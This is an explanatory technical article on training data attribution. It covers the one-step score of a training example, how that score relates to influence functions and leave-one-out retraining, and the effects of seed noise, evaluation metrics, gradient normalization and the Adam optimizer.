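# One-step scoring of training examples and its relation to influence functions

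## What it means for a training example to change held-out loss

Training data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the individual examples it learned from. Its practical aim is to identify which training examples reduced the model's errors on data it never saw in training, and which increased them. With reliable attributions, people can correct mislabelled examples, find data that an attacker planted, or choose better data for the next model.

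The obvious way to measure how a training example changes held-out loss is to delete it, retrain, and compare the two models' losses. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, framed the problem this way and called retraining for each removed point "prohibitively slow". Measuring all $n$ examples in a data set takes $n+1$ training runs, one on the full set and one without each example. Their handwritten-digit experiments used 55,000 training images, so even at a minute per run, a single machine would need about 38 days. Most organisations cannot afford to train a large language model even once.

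Researchers therefore make estimates from a model they already have, which takes less compute. The one-step score is the drop in error on held-out data after one simulated training step on a single example. The influence function, an older tool from statistics, estimates how that error would change if the example counted slightly more or less in training. The accuracy of either estimate depends on what it is compared with, and researchers have compared them with several different quantities, often calling them by the same name.

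### Parameters, losses and gradients

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, collected in a vector $\theta$ of length $p$. Training sets their values using examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each of which might be an image with its label or a passage of text. The loss $\ell(z, \theta)$ is a number for how badly the model does on example $z$, so lower is better. For classifiers and language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The training loss averages this over the training set, and the held-out loss averages it over $m$ validation examples $v_1, \dots, v_m$ that played no part in training:

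$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta), \qquad L_{\text{val}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(v_j, \theta).$$

Many papers use one held-out example at a time and call it a query. This is the case $m = 1$. The effect on a larger held-out set is the average of the effects on its members.

The gradient $\nabla \ell(z, \theta)$ is the vector of the loss's $p$ partial derivatives, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far. Training rarely uses one example or the whole data set for a step. It uses a minibatch $B_t$, a small group of examples that changes from step to step:

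$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|} \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(z, \theta_t).$$

This rule is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Any rule for turning gradients into updates is called an optimizer. Most large models now use an optimizer called AdamW, which rescales each coordinate of the update and carries momentum from earlier steps. One pass through the training data is an epoch, and a saved copy of the parameters is a checkpoint.

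The Hessian $H = \nabla^2 L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$ is the $p \times p$ matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, or equivalently how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. A model with a million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so much of the work on influence functions concerns how to avoid forming the full matrix.

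### Several effects under one name

The literature has no standard sign convention. Throughout, a positive score means that the example lowers held-out loss. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, call such examples proponents and call examples that raise the loss opponents. Koh and Liang's influence score has the opposite sign because it is the rate at which the loss rises as the example gains weight. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, use both signs, so a helpful example scores positive when they leave it out and negative when they train on it once more.

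What an investigator can measure depends on their level of access. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels, all of which include the training data. At the first, the investigator has the training algorithm and can rerun training on altered data. At the second, they have checkpoints saved during training and details such as learning rates, but cannot rerun any of it. At the third, they have the final parameters but no checkpoints or training algorithm, which is the usual position of anyone who downloads an open-weights model.

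| Effect | Difference of two held-out losses | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | $L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{-i}) - L_{\text{val}}(\theta)$ | Training algorithm |
| Single-use removal | $L_{\text{val}}(\theta'_T) - L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)$ | Training algorithm and a record of the run |
| Further training | $L_{\text{val}}(\theta^f + \Delta_{-i}) - L_{\text{val}}(\theta^f + \Delta)$ | Final model |
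| Adding a new example | $L_{\text{val}}(\theta) - L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{+z})$ | Final model, if the addition is extra training |
| Removing a group | $L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{-S}) - L_{\text{val}}(\theta)$ | Training algorithm |

Every row requires more than checkpoints. Checkpoints let an investigator estimate what an example did during training, but removing the example means rerunning training from some point.

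*Leave-one-out retraining* compares the model $\theta$ trained on all the data with a model $\theta_{-i}$ trained from scratch without example $i$. It is the oldest of these quantities. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces it to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work on regression. Pruthi and colleagues point out that if the data contain two copies of an example, deleting one is likely to change nothing, even when the pair matters a great deal. A leave-one-out effect of zero therefore does not show that the model learned nothing from the example.

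There is also more than one way to delete an example. Removing it from the data file and reshuffling would change every later minibatch, mixing the example's effect with that of a new ordering. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on attribution for large models, avoids this by removing the example from its original minibatch, which shrinks from eight examples to seven, and leaving the other minibatches unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues keep the example in place and give its loss a weight of zero.

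*Single-use removal* is narrower. It starts from a recorded training run of $T$ steps in which the example appeared in the minibatch at step $s$. We return to $\theta_s$, leave the example's gradient out of that one update, and replay the remaining steps with the same minibatches to reach new final parameters $\theta'_T$. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, call this trajectory-specific leave-one-out and credit the idea to Hara and colleagues in 2019. They argue for it because developers often train language models for a single epoch, so each example is used once, and its effect depends on what comes before and after that use. Two identical passages, one early in the run and one late, can have quite different single-use effects, whereas an influence function gives them the same score. The two kinds of removal differ in a ten-epoch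 run, because single-use removal leaves nine of the example's ten uses in place.

*Further training* starts from the finished model $\theta^f$. The investigator continues training it on the full data, which moves the parameters by $\Delta$, and separately continues training it without example $i$, which moves them by $\Delta_{-i}$. The investigator then compares the two continued models with each other rather than with $\theta^f$. Wei and colleagues explain that training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so continuing changes the model even when no example is left out, and subtracting one change from the other removes this drift. They also say that this answers a different question from retraining. An investigator who has only the finished parameters cannot determine what an example contributed to the model, but can measure how sensitive the model now is to that example's presence.

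This difference is easy to miss in older results. Koh and Liang present their well-known neural network comparison as leave-one-out retraining, but for each of 100 removed images they continued from the already trained parameters for 30,000 steps, which is closer to further training by the definitions above. The experimenter chooses the number of steps, so it is part of the definition of the effect. The horizon is the number of later training steps over which one follows an example's effect. In single-use removal, it is the number of steps left in the original run.

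*Adding a new example* works for data the model has never seen, so it is the natural quantity to use when deciding what to train on next. Here $\theta_{+z}$ is the model after it has also trained on $z$. The simplest version, which Nguyen and colleagues call an additional training step, adds $z$ with a single gradient step. The one-step score simulates this version. *LoRIF* uses a closely related measure, the tail-patch test, to compare attribution methods on models too large to retrain. The test takes one more training step on the examples a method ranks highest for a query and measures whether the model's probability for the query's correct text goes up.

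Removing a training example can change a model much more than taking another step on it. If the model has fitted the example almost perfectly, the gradient on that example is close to zero, and another step barely moves the parameters. Retraining without the example may still change the model substantially if nothing else in the data provides the same information. A correctly computed score can therefore predict the effect of an extra step accurately but not the effect of removal.

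Data cleaning usually means *removing a group* $S$ of examples. Nearly every method predicts the effect by adding up the scores of the group's members. The guide to *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library for data attribution, states the assumption that the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects. This can fail for duplicates, since removing either copy alone may have almost no effect while removing both has a large one. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples often have a joint effect larger than the sum of their separate ones. The Shapley value, from game theory, would account for such interactions by considering every possible subset, which would require $2^n$ training runs.

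### Why one retraining is a noisy target

Training on the same data with a different random seed produces a different model with a different held-out loss. The seed is a number that fixes the random initial values of the parameters and the random order of the minibatches. Even with the same seed, graphics processors can round the same sums differently from one run to the next.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, accordingly treat a training run as one draw from a probability distribution over models, with the data set determining the distribution. On this view the leave-one-out effect is a difference between two averages over seeds $\xi$:

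$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{-i}(\xi))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L_{\text{val}}(\theta(\xi))\big].$$

Training once with an example and once without it gives only one draw from each distribution of held-out loss. Suppose that removing the example truly raises held-out loss by 0.001, and that changing the seed moves the loss by about 0.01 (one standard deviation). The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.014, fourteen times the effect. Reducing the uncertainty to half the size of the effect takes 800 pairs of runs for this one example. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that, in general, precision $\sigma$ requires on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs per example and $n/\sigma^2$ for the whole data set. The proportions in this example are plausible, since Nguyen and colleagues found that seed noise often exceeded the effect itself in small image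 classifiers.

Experimenters can reduce the noise by giving the models with and without the example the same seed, which cancels part of it. How much cancels depends on how similar the two runs remain. For each of 50 seeds, the *LoRIF* experiments trained one full model and 50 models with one example missing. Measuring the effects of 50 training sequences therefore took 2,550 runs of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Single-use removal eliminates more of the noise because it holds everything about one run fixed except the missing use. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, find that only a relatively small error from rounding and hardware remains. However, the result applies only to that run, and another seed might give a different one.

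Another option is to remove many examples at once, which changes the loss more than removing one. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that the effect of removing a group is a more stable target than the effect of removing a single example. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) uses expected leave-some-out retraining, which removes a random subset, retrains with several seeds, and averages the results.

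In a toy regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal shifted the mean prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A score that measures only the average effect would miss such a point.

### Measuring agreement

Once an experiment has produced measured effects $a_1, \dots, a_k$ for $k$ examples, and a method has produced scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, some number has to express how well they match. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line with positive slope:

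$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}.$$

Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it depends only on whether the two lists put the examples in the same order. Cosine similarity omits the subtraction of the means:

$$\cos(a, s) = \frac{\sum_i a_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity, Pearson correlation and Spearman correlation all run from $-1$ to $1$, and multiplying every score by the same positive number changes none of them, but they can disagree sharply. If the measured effects are 2, 1, −1 and −2 and the scores are 5, 4, 2 and 1, Pearson and Spearman correlation are both exactly 1, even though the two harmful examples have positive scores, which would mean they are helpful. Cosine similarity is 0.47. Wei and colleagues prefer cosine similarity for this reason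 and describe it as the more demanding measure. If the scores are instead 100, 1, −1 and −2, the order is still perfect and Spearman correlation stays at 1, while Pearson correlation falls to 0.75. Spearman correlation is a reasonable guide for someone who only wants the best tenth of a data set, but deleting everything harmful also depends on where zero falls among the scores.

The linear datamodeling score applies rank correlation to groups. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced it as a common test for attribution methods. The experimenter draws $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, all of the same size (often half the data), and trains a model on each. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. For one query, the linear datamodeling score is

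$$\text{LDS} = \text{Spearman}_{\,j = 1, \dots, M}\Big( f(\theta_{S_j}),\; \sum_{i \in S_j} s_i \Big),$$

and the reported figure is the average over queries. Here $f$ is a model output. With positive scores standing for lower loss, it has to be one that rises as predictions improve, such as the negative of the loss.

Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough, and the same models can be reused for every query and every method being compared, which explains much of the measure's popularity. The measure tests sums of scores over very different data sets, so a method can do well on it without predicting the effect of removing any single example, and one wildly wrong score can spoil the prediction for every subset that includes that example.

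Seed noise drags this measure down as well. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, define the target as the expected output over seeds, which experimenters approximate by averaging $R$ runs per subset, commonly five. Let $\lambda$ be the variance that seeds cause in the output divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes. If $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation with the noise-free target, the correlation that the experiment tends to show is

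$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}.$$

The Spearman version behaves much the same, differing by no more than about 0.02 in their tests. Their median estimate of $\lambda$ was 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks. With $\lambda$ at 3.43, a perfect method would show a correlation of about 0.77 with five seeds per subset and about 0.48 with one. A low score may therefore come from a poor method or from too few retrainings, and scores from experiments with different models or numbers of seeds are not directly comparable.

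## The one-step score and its gradient form

To find the one-step score of an example $z$, we start from the current parameters $\theta$, take one gradient step on $z$ alone, and subtract the held-out loss after the step from the held-out loss before it:

$$s(z) = L_{\text{val}}(\theta) - L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta - \eta \nabla \ell(z, \theta)\big).$$

The step is only simulated, and the parameters return to $\theta$ afterwards, so every example is scored from the same parameters. The example can come from the training set or be new to the model. Its score depends on $\theta$ and the learning rate $\eta$ as well as on $z$, so it changes as training proceeds.

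This definition involves no approximation. The approximation that most of the literature uses comes from a Taylor series, which expresses a function near a point through its derivatives at that point. Write $g_z = \nabla \ell(z, \theta)$ for the example's gradient, $g_{\text{val}} = \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)$ for the held-out gradient, and $H_{\text{val}} = \nabla^2 L_{\text{val}}(\theta)$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the held-out loss. Then

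$$s(z) = \underbrace{\eta\, g_{\text{val}}^\top g_z}_{\text{gradient dot product}} - \underbrace{\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_z^\top H_{\text{val}}\, g_z}_{\text{curvature term}} + O(\eta^3).$$

The gradient dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a step downhill on the example's loss is also downhill on the held-out loss. The curvature term measures how the slope of the held-out loss changes along the step. If that loss curves upward in the direction of the step, its slope flattens and the loss falls by less than the starting slope would suggest. The matrix $H_{\text{val}}$ is the Hessian of the held-out loss, whereas influence functions use the inverse Hessian of the training loss.

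Dropping the curvature term leaves an error proportional to $\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate halves the gradient dot product and quarters the error, so the error as a share of the estimate also halves. That share is

$$\frac{\eta\, g_z^\top H_{\text{val}}\, g_z}{2\, g_{\text{val}}^\top g_z},$$

and when it passes 1 the step overshoots and raises the held-out loss, even though the dot product is positive. This happens most easily when the gradients are almost perpendicular, because the denominator is then close to zero. With upward curvature the errors also all have the same sign. The dot product makes helpful examples look more helpful than they are and harmful ones less harmful.

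### A two-parameter example

Suppose a model has two parameters. The training loss and the held-out loss both have curvature 100 in the first parameter and 1 in the second, and the parameters don't interact in either loss. The held-out gradient is $(1, 1)$ and the learning rate is 0.01. Example A has gradient $(1, 0)$ and example B has gradient $(0, 0.5)$.

| | Gradient dot product | Curvature term | One-step score |
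|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$ | $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01^2 \times 100 \times 1^2 = 0.005$ | 0.005 |
| B | $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$ | $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01^2 \times 1 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0000125$ | 0.0049875 |

By the dot product, A is twice as valuable as B. The measured drops are almost equal, because A's step runs along the steep direction and curvature cancels half of its benefit. (The losses here are quadratic, so the expansion stops at the second term and the scores are exact.)

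Whether A or B scores higher depends on the learning rate. At 0.001, the dot product gives a good estimate of A's score, 0.001 against an actual 0.00095, an error of about 5%. B scores higher than A once the learning rate exceeds roughly 0.01003. At 0.02, A's step moves the first parameter across the valley to a point with the same loss, so A scores zero, while B scores 0.00995. The dot product ranks A first at every learning rate, because changing $\eta$ multiplies all the estimates by the same factor. An influence function, which divides by curvature, would always rank B first.

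### Running the step or taking the dot product

Measuring the one-step score directly requires evaluating the whole held-out set again after each simulated step. According to *Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Sasoglu and Montanari, 2026), this takes $N+1$ full evaluations for $N$ candidate examples. The paper's experiments had 36,864 candidates and 1,024 held-out examples, so direct scoring would have taken nearly 38 million forward passes (a forward pass runs the model on one example to get its loss), plus one gradient per candidate.

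The gradient dot product needs one held-out gradient and one gradient per candidate, which in the same setting is about 38,000 gradients and no further evaluations. Each gradient takes more compute than a forward pass because it also requires a backward pass through the network's layers to find the derivative for every parameter. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, found that computing gradients for an image model took up to 10.92 times as long as running the model forward and 5.36 times as much memory. Even so, the dot product requires far less compute than direct scoring. The advantages of direct scoring are that it includes curvature automatically and that one simulated step gives the effect on each held-out example separately.

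The remaining expense is that standard software returns the average gradient of a minibatch, and the dot product needs each example's own. Running examples one at a time wastes most of a graphics processor's capacity, and holding a batch of separate gradients in memory takes as many copies of a model-sized vector as there are examples. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid both problems with a shortcut they call the ghost dot-product. In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the gradient for one example is the outer product of two vectors: the layer's input $a$ and the error signal $\delta$ that the backward pass delivers to its output. For two examples, the inner product of the gradients therefore factors:

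$$\big\langle \delta_1 a_1^\top,\; \delta_2 a_2^\top \big\rangle = (\delta_1^\top \delta_2)\,(a_1^\top a_2).$$

If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each example's gradient has a million entries, but the right-hand side needs only two inner products between vectors of length 1,000. Adding the results over layers gives the inner product for the whole network. With text, each example has many positions per layer, and the formula must sum over pairs of positions. One backward pass over the minibatch and the held-out example together produces all the vectors, so with enough memory, training with scores runs about as fast as training without them. The held-out examples must be available before training starts.

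An investigator who wants to score the same candidates against new queries later has to store their gradients in some form. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) train only a small set of added parameters, which for a model with 7 billion parameters cuts the gradient to less than 2% of the model's size. They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix to compress it to 8,192 numbers. Such random projections roughly preserve dot products, so the compressed gradients can still be used for scoring.

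### How well the dot product predicts one update

An experimenter can check the first-order estimate during ordinary training by comparing the predicted change in loss with the actual change after an update. Pruthi and colleagues did this on 100 test images for a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. For each update, they summed the gradient dot products between the test image and each minibatch example, divided the sum by the batch size, and compared the result with the change in the test image's loss. The Pearson correlation between the two was 0.978.

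That is a strong result for a small network, but it is limited evidence of accuracy. Pearson correlation ignores scale, so doubling every prediction would not change it. It also gives more weight to updates with large changes in loss, which probably come mostly from early training, than to the many small ones.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* does test scale, on GPT-2 small. The researchers drew 20 random subsets of a training batch, computed the actual change in held-out loss from a plain gradient step on each subset, and measured each estimate's error as a fraction of that change. After they discarded the 20% most extreme cases, the average error of the first-order estimate was generally below 5% at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ and below 10% at $10^{-4}$. Adding the curvature term reduced these to 2% and 4%.

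The relative error grew when the learning rate fell, although the Taylor series implies it should shrink. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* attributes this to numerical error and to the smaller change in loss in the denominator. The smaller denominator alone cannot explain the increase, because the curvature term shrinks faster than the change in loss. Rounding error can explain it, because its size stays about the same however small the step is. Rounding also limits direct measurement of very small steps. Below some learning rate, the rounding error in the measured drop in loss is larger than the curvature error in the dot product.

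Both experiments used updates on groups of examples, and a single example's step can be easier or harder to predict than those. In a minibatch of 100, each example moves the parameters by only a hundredth of the learning rate times its gradient. At that scale, curvature would reduce A's score in the two-parameter example by 0.5%, compared with 50% for a full step on A alone. A score computed with the full learning rate on one example can therefore be much less linear than the training run it is meant to describe.

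Curvature also makes the members of a minibatch interact. Suppose an update adds together the gradients of two copies of A, with the learning rate still 0.01. The first parameter moves by 0.02, and the held-out loss does not change at all, although either copy alone would lower it by 0.005. A and B together lower the loss by 0.0099875, exactly the sum of their separate scores, because their gradients lie in directions that do not interact. Gradient dot products always add up, so they miss this difference. The second-order formula in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* handles it by splitting each pair's interaction equally between the two examples:

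$$\eta\, g_{\text{val}}^\top g_z - \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_z^\top H_{\text{val}} \sum_{j \in B_t} g_j.$$

This score equals the Shapley value for a single update, to second order, and computing it requires no retraining. Each copy of A receives a score of zero.

### Exchanging the roles of training and held-out data

An inner product has the same value in either order, so the gradient dot product also estimates the effect of a different step. Move the parameters by a gradient step on the held-out set, and look at the loss on a training example $x$:

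$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta) - L_{\text{val}}(\theta - \eta g_x) \;\approx\; \eta\, g_{\text{val}}^\top g_x \;\approx\; \ell(x, \theta) - \ell(x, \theta - \eta g_{\text{val}}).$$

To first order, one training step on $x$ lowers the held-out loss by as much as one step on the held-out set lowers the loss on $x$. The second quantity takes much less compute for a large pool, because the same held-out step can be used for every candidate. Each candidate then needs only two forward passes, one with the old parameters and one with the new.

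The two sides differ in their curvature terms, which are $\tfrac{\eta^2}{2} g_x^\top H_{\text{val}}\, g_x$ on the left and $\tfrac{\eta^2}{2} g_{\text{val}}^\top H_x\, g_{\text{val}}$ on the right, where $H_x$ holds the second derivatives of the loss on $x$. Suppose that in the two-parameter example the losses on A and B also each have curvatures 100 and 1. A held-out step with learning rate 0.01 lowers the loss on A by 0.00495, close to A's one-step score of 0.005. The same step raises the loss on B by 0.00005, although B's one-step score is 0.0049875, because the large held-out gradient in the steep direction makes the step overshoot. At a learning rate of 0.001, the losses drop by 0.00095 for A and 0.00045 for B, against one-step scores of 0.00095 and 0.0005, so the symmetry holds fairly well.

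Jain and colleagues therefore use a learning rate for the held-out data that is one tenth of the rate for ordinary training. They first train a model for one epoch on a random subset of the pool. They then train a copy of it for one epoch on the held-out set and score each remaining candidate by how much its loss differs between the two models. They repeat this over several epochs and average the scores. An epoch on 1,024 held-out examples in batches of 16 is 64 updates, so the method relies on the symmetry holding well beyond one step. Two of their three ways of combining changes across words also depart from the identity, because one takes the absolute value of each change and the other ignores words on which the model got worse.

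Jain and colleagues compared the one-step score with *LESS*, which computes a gradient for every candidate. For data that teaches a language model to follow instructions, scoring took 2 hours 3 minutes, compared with 4 hours 5 minutes for *LESS*, and used 1.84 gigabytes of disk instead of 4.9. For finding people's names in text, scoring took 8 minutes instead of 46.

Ko and colleagues propose that a similar symmetry holds for full training. They hypothesize that the change in a test point's loss when a training example is removed correlates with the change in the training example's loss when the test point is added to the training set. For logistic regression, a simple model that they could train almost without randomness, the Pearson correlation between the two changes was 0.9975 on handwritten digits and 0.9673 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Spearman correlations were lower,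 at 0.90 and 0.81, which they attribute to many examples having nearly equal effects.

For neural networks, random variation between training runs hid the effects of single examples, so the experiment used 30 groups of training images, each with a different share of wrong labels, from none to all. The two effects again correlated well (Pearson correlation of 0.964 on digits and 0.855 on CIFAR-10). However, groups that differ this much are easy to put in order, so the result is little evidence of whether the symmetry would hold for individual examples in a neural network.

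Ko and colleagues' algorithm, Forward-INF, starts from the finished model, takes several gradient steps on the test point, then runs each training example through the model with the old and new parameters. By default, the steps raise the loss on the test point. Ko and colleagues reason that lowering it would change too little to measure, because the model usually fits the test point well already, though both directions worked about equally well in their experiments. To first order, reversing the direction only reverses the sign of the scores. In a test that traced a language model's factual statements to their sources, Forward-INF handled more than four times as many queries per minute as the gradient method of Pruthi and colleagues.

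The exchange is efficient only when the held-out data is small and a single combined score is enough. Scoring 1,000 queries separately would require 1,000 modified models and 1,000 passes over the training pool, whereas stored gradients can be reused without further passes.

### Early versions of the score

Several groups developed the method independently, and not all of the early work was about attribution. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) wanted to train image classifiers on data with many wrong labels or imbalanced classes. They assumed a small, clean held-out set was available and used it to choose a weight for each example at every update.

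Their algorithm gives each example $i$ in the minibatch a weight $\epsilon_i$ and simulates the update $\theta - \eta \sum_i \epsilon_i\, g_i$. It then differentiates the held-out loss with respect to each weight at $\epsilon = 0$:

$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial \epsilon_i} L_{\text{val}}\Big(\theta - \eta \sum_j \epsilon_j\, g_j\Big)\Big|_{\epsilon = 0} = \eta\, g_{\text{val}}^\top g_i.$$

This is exactly the gradient dot product. It has no curvature error because a derivative at zero describes an infinitely small step. The algorithm sets negative values to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and uses them as weights for the real update. An example whose gradient opposes the held-out gradient thus has no effect on that update. Ren and colleagues estimate that the method takes about three times as long as ordinary training. They also wrote out the layer-by-layer factorization behind the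 later ghost dot-product, though their general implementation used automatic differentiation. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) analyses a reweighting scheme that simulates the same kind of step.

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021, first presented in 2019) tries to explain how a network became more accurate than its training data. The researchers had trained it to align satellite photographs with maps of buildings, using maps that were themselves badly aligned. The network's corrections still cut the median error from 18 pixels to 3.5. The researchers proposed that errors average out over similar examples, so they needed a definition of similarity. They defined two inputs as similar if an additional training step that changes the network's output on one also changes its output on the other.

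For a network with a single output $f_\theta(x)$, this gives the inner product $k(x, x') = \nabla f_\theta(x)^\top \nabla f_\theta(x')$, along with a version that divides by the lengths of both gradients. Charpiat and colleagues chose gradients of the output instead of the loss because loss gradients depend on the labels. Once a network has trained on noisy labels, the remaining errors are mostly noise, and the loss gradients inherit their random signs. The chain rule connects their measure to the gradient dot product:

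$$\nabla \ell(x, \theta)^\top \nabla \ell(x', \theta) = \frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial f}\,\frac{\partial \ell(x')}{\partial f}\; k(x, x').$$

The dot product is the similarity of the two inputs multiplied by how wrong the model currently is on each. For squared error, each error term is proportional to the difference between prediction and label. Two very similar inputs with errors in opposite directions get a negative score, since correcting one makes the other worse. An example with an unusually large error gets a large score, positive or negative, with almost any example that resembles it even slightly.

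### Large gradients and normalization

The last property causes trouble in practice. The score's gradient form equals $\eta\, \|g_{\text{val}}\|\, \|g_z\| \cos(g_{\text{val}}, g_z)$, and the held-out gradient is the same for all candidates, so an example can rank highly because its gradient is long, well aligned with the held-out gradient, or both. Mislabelled and unusual examples tend to have long gradients because the model fits them badly.

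Ko and colleagues saw the consequences when they used test images that were also in the CIFAR-10 training set and checked whether each method ranked the duplicate first. The gradient method of Pruthi and colleagues did so in only 2% to 6% of cases. The duplicate's gradient pointed in the right direction, but other images had longer gradients pointing roughly the same way. Forward-INF ranked the duplicate first every time. The two methods compute the same quantity to first order, so Forward-INF presumably did better because it takes several steps, which go beyond the first-order range, or because of differences in implementation, such as the common practice of using gradients from only the last layer.

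Influence functions have the same problem. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places, and the model gave those images' correct labels an average probability of 0.511. The same poorly fitted images kept appearing as explanations for unrelated predictions.

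Their remedy was to compare examples at an equal size of parameter change. For the one-step score, this means giving each example its own learning rate, so that every step has the same length $r$. The first-order drop in held-out loss is then

$$r\, \|g_{\text{val}}\| \cos(g_{\text{val}}, g_z),$$

and ranking by it is the same as ranking by cosine similarity. Barshan and colleagues applied the corresponding correction to influence functions by dividing each score by the length of the parameter change it predicts. The five-image lists then contained 26,430 different images on average, with a mean probability of 0.928 for the correct label.

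Another reason to normalize is that longer passages of text tend to have shorter gradients. A language model's loss on a passage is usually the average over its tokens (the words or word fragments it predicts one at a time), so the gradient is an average of token gradients, which partly cancel. Xia and colleagues found that ranking by the dot product strongly favoured short training examples and led to markedly worse models, so they switched to cosine similarity. Jain and colleagues used loss differences rather than gradients and also found a bias toward short examples, because an average over fewer tokens varies more. They sorted the pool into ten groups by length and chose equally from each.

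Cosine similarity, the normalized score, measures only how well the direction of the step suits the held-out data and no longer estimates how much the held-out loss will fall. In the two-parameter example, A and B both have a cosine of about 0.71 with the held-out gradient, although A's dot product is twice B's. An example that the model has almost completely learned has a tiny gradient and a one-step score near zero, but it can still have a cosine close to 1. For a single-output network, the chain rule above shows that normalizing removes the size of both errors and leaves only their signs and the normalized similarity of Charpiat and colleagues. Cosine similarity is therefore useful for finding related training examples, but less suitable for predicting the effect of an actual update, in which badly fitted examples move the parameters further.

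### When the step uses Adam

So far the simulated step has been plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, keeps two running averages for each parameter: $m$, of past gradients, and $v$, of their squares. A step on example $z$ updates both and then moves the parameters (all operations apply to each parameter separately):

$$m' = \beta_1 m + (1 - \beta_1)\, g_z, \qquad v' = \beta_2 v + (1 - \beta_2)\, g_z^2, \qquad \theta' = \theta - \eta\, \frac{m'}{\sqrt{v'} + \epsilon}.$$

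Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula omits a correction that matters mainly in the first updates. Pruthi and colleagues note that the first-order argument still works for other optimizers if the step is small and the actual parameter change replaces the gradient. The estimated drop in held-out loss is then $\eta\, g_{\text{val}}^\top \big(m' / (\sqrt{v'} + \epsilon)\big)$.

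With momentum, part of the step does not depend on $z$, because $m$ still holds earlier gradients. Even an example with a gradient of zero therefore moves the parameters. When $v$ barely changes, this adds nearly the same amount to every candidate's score, which does not change the ranking but shifts the cutoff between helpful and harmful examples. Subtracting the score of a step with $g_z = 0$ removes this offset.

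Dividing by $\sqrt{v'}$ changes the ranking. Suppose $\sqrt{v}$ is 10 for the first parameter in the two-parameter example and 1 for the second, because past gradients were larger in the steep direction. Ignoring momentum, B's estimated score is five times A's, whereas with plain gradient descent it was half. The division also limits the effect of outliers. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a single example's gradient, however large, can move any one parameter by only about 3.2 times the learning rate. A plain dot product has no such limit, so it exaggerates the effect a badly fitted example would have under Adam.

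The symmetry between training and held-out data holds if $v$ stays fixed, because both steps then divide by the same numbers. It fails if the step's own gradient noticeably changes $v$, or if the momentum in the two steps is not subtracted.

Xia and colleagues replace the example's gradient with its Adam update and compute the cosine between that update and the held-out gradient. The update requires values of $m$ and $v$, which they get from a short training run on a random 5% of the data. The scores therefore depend on which examples were in that run.

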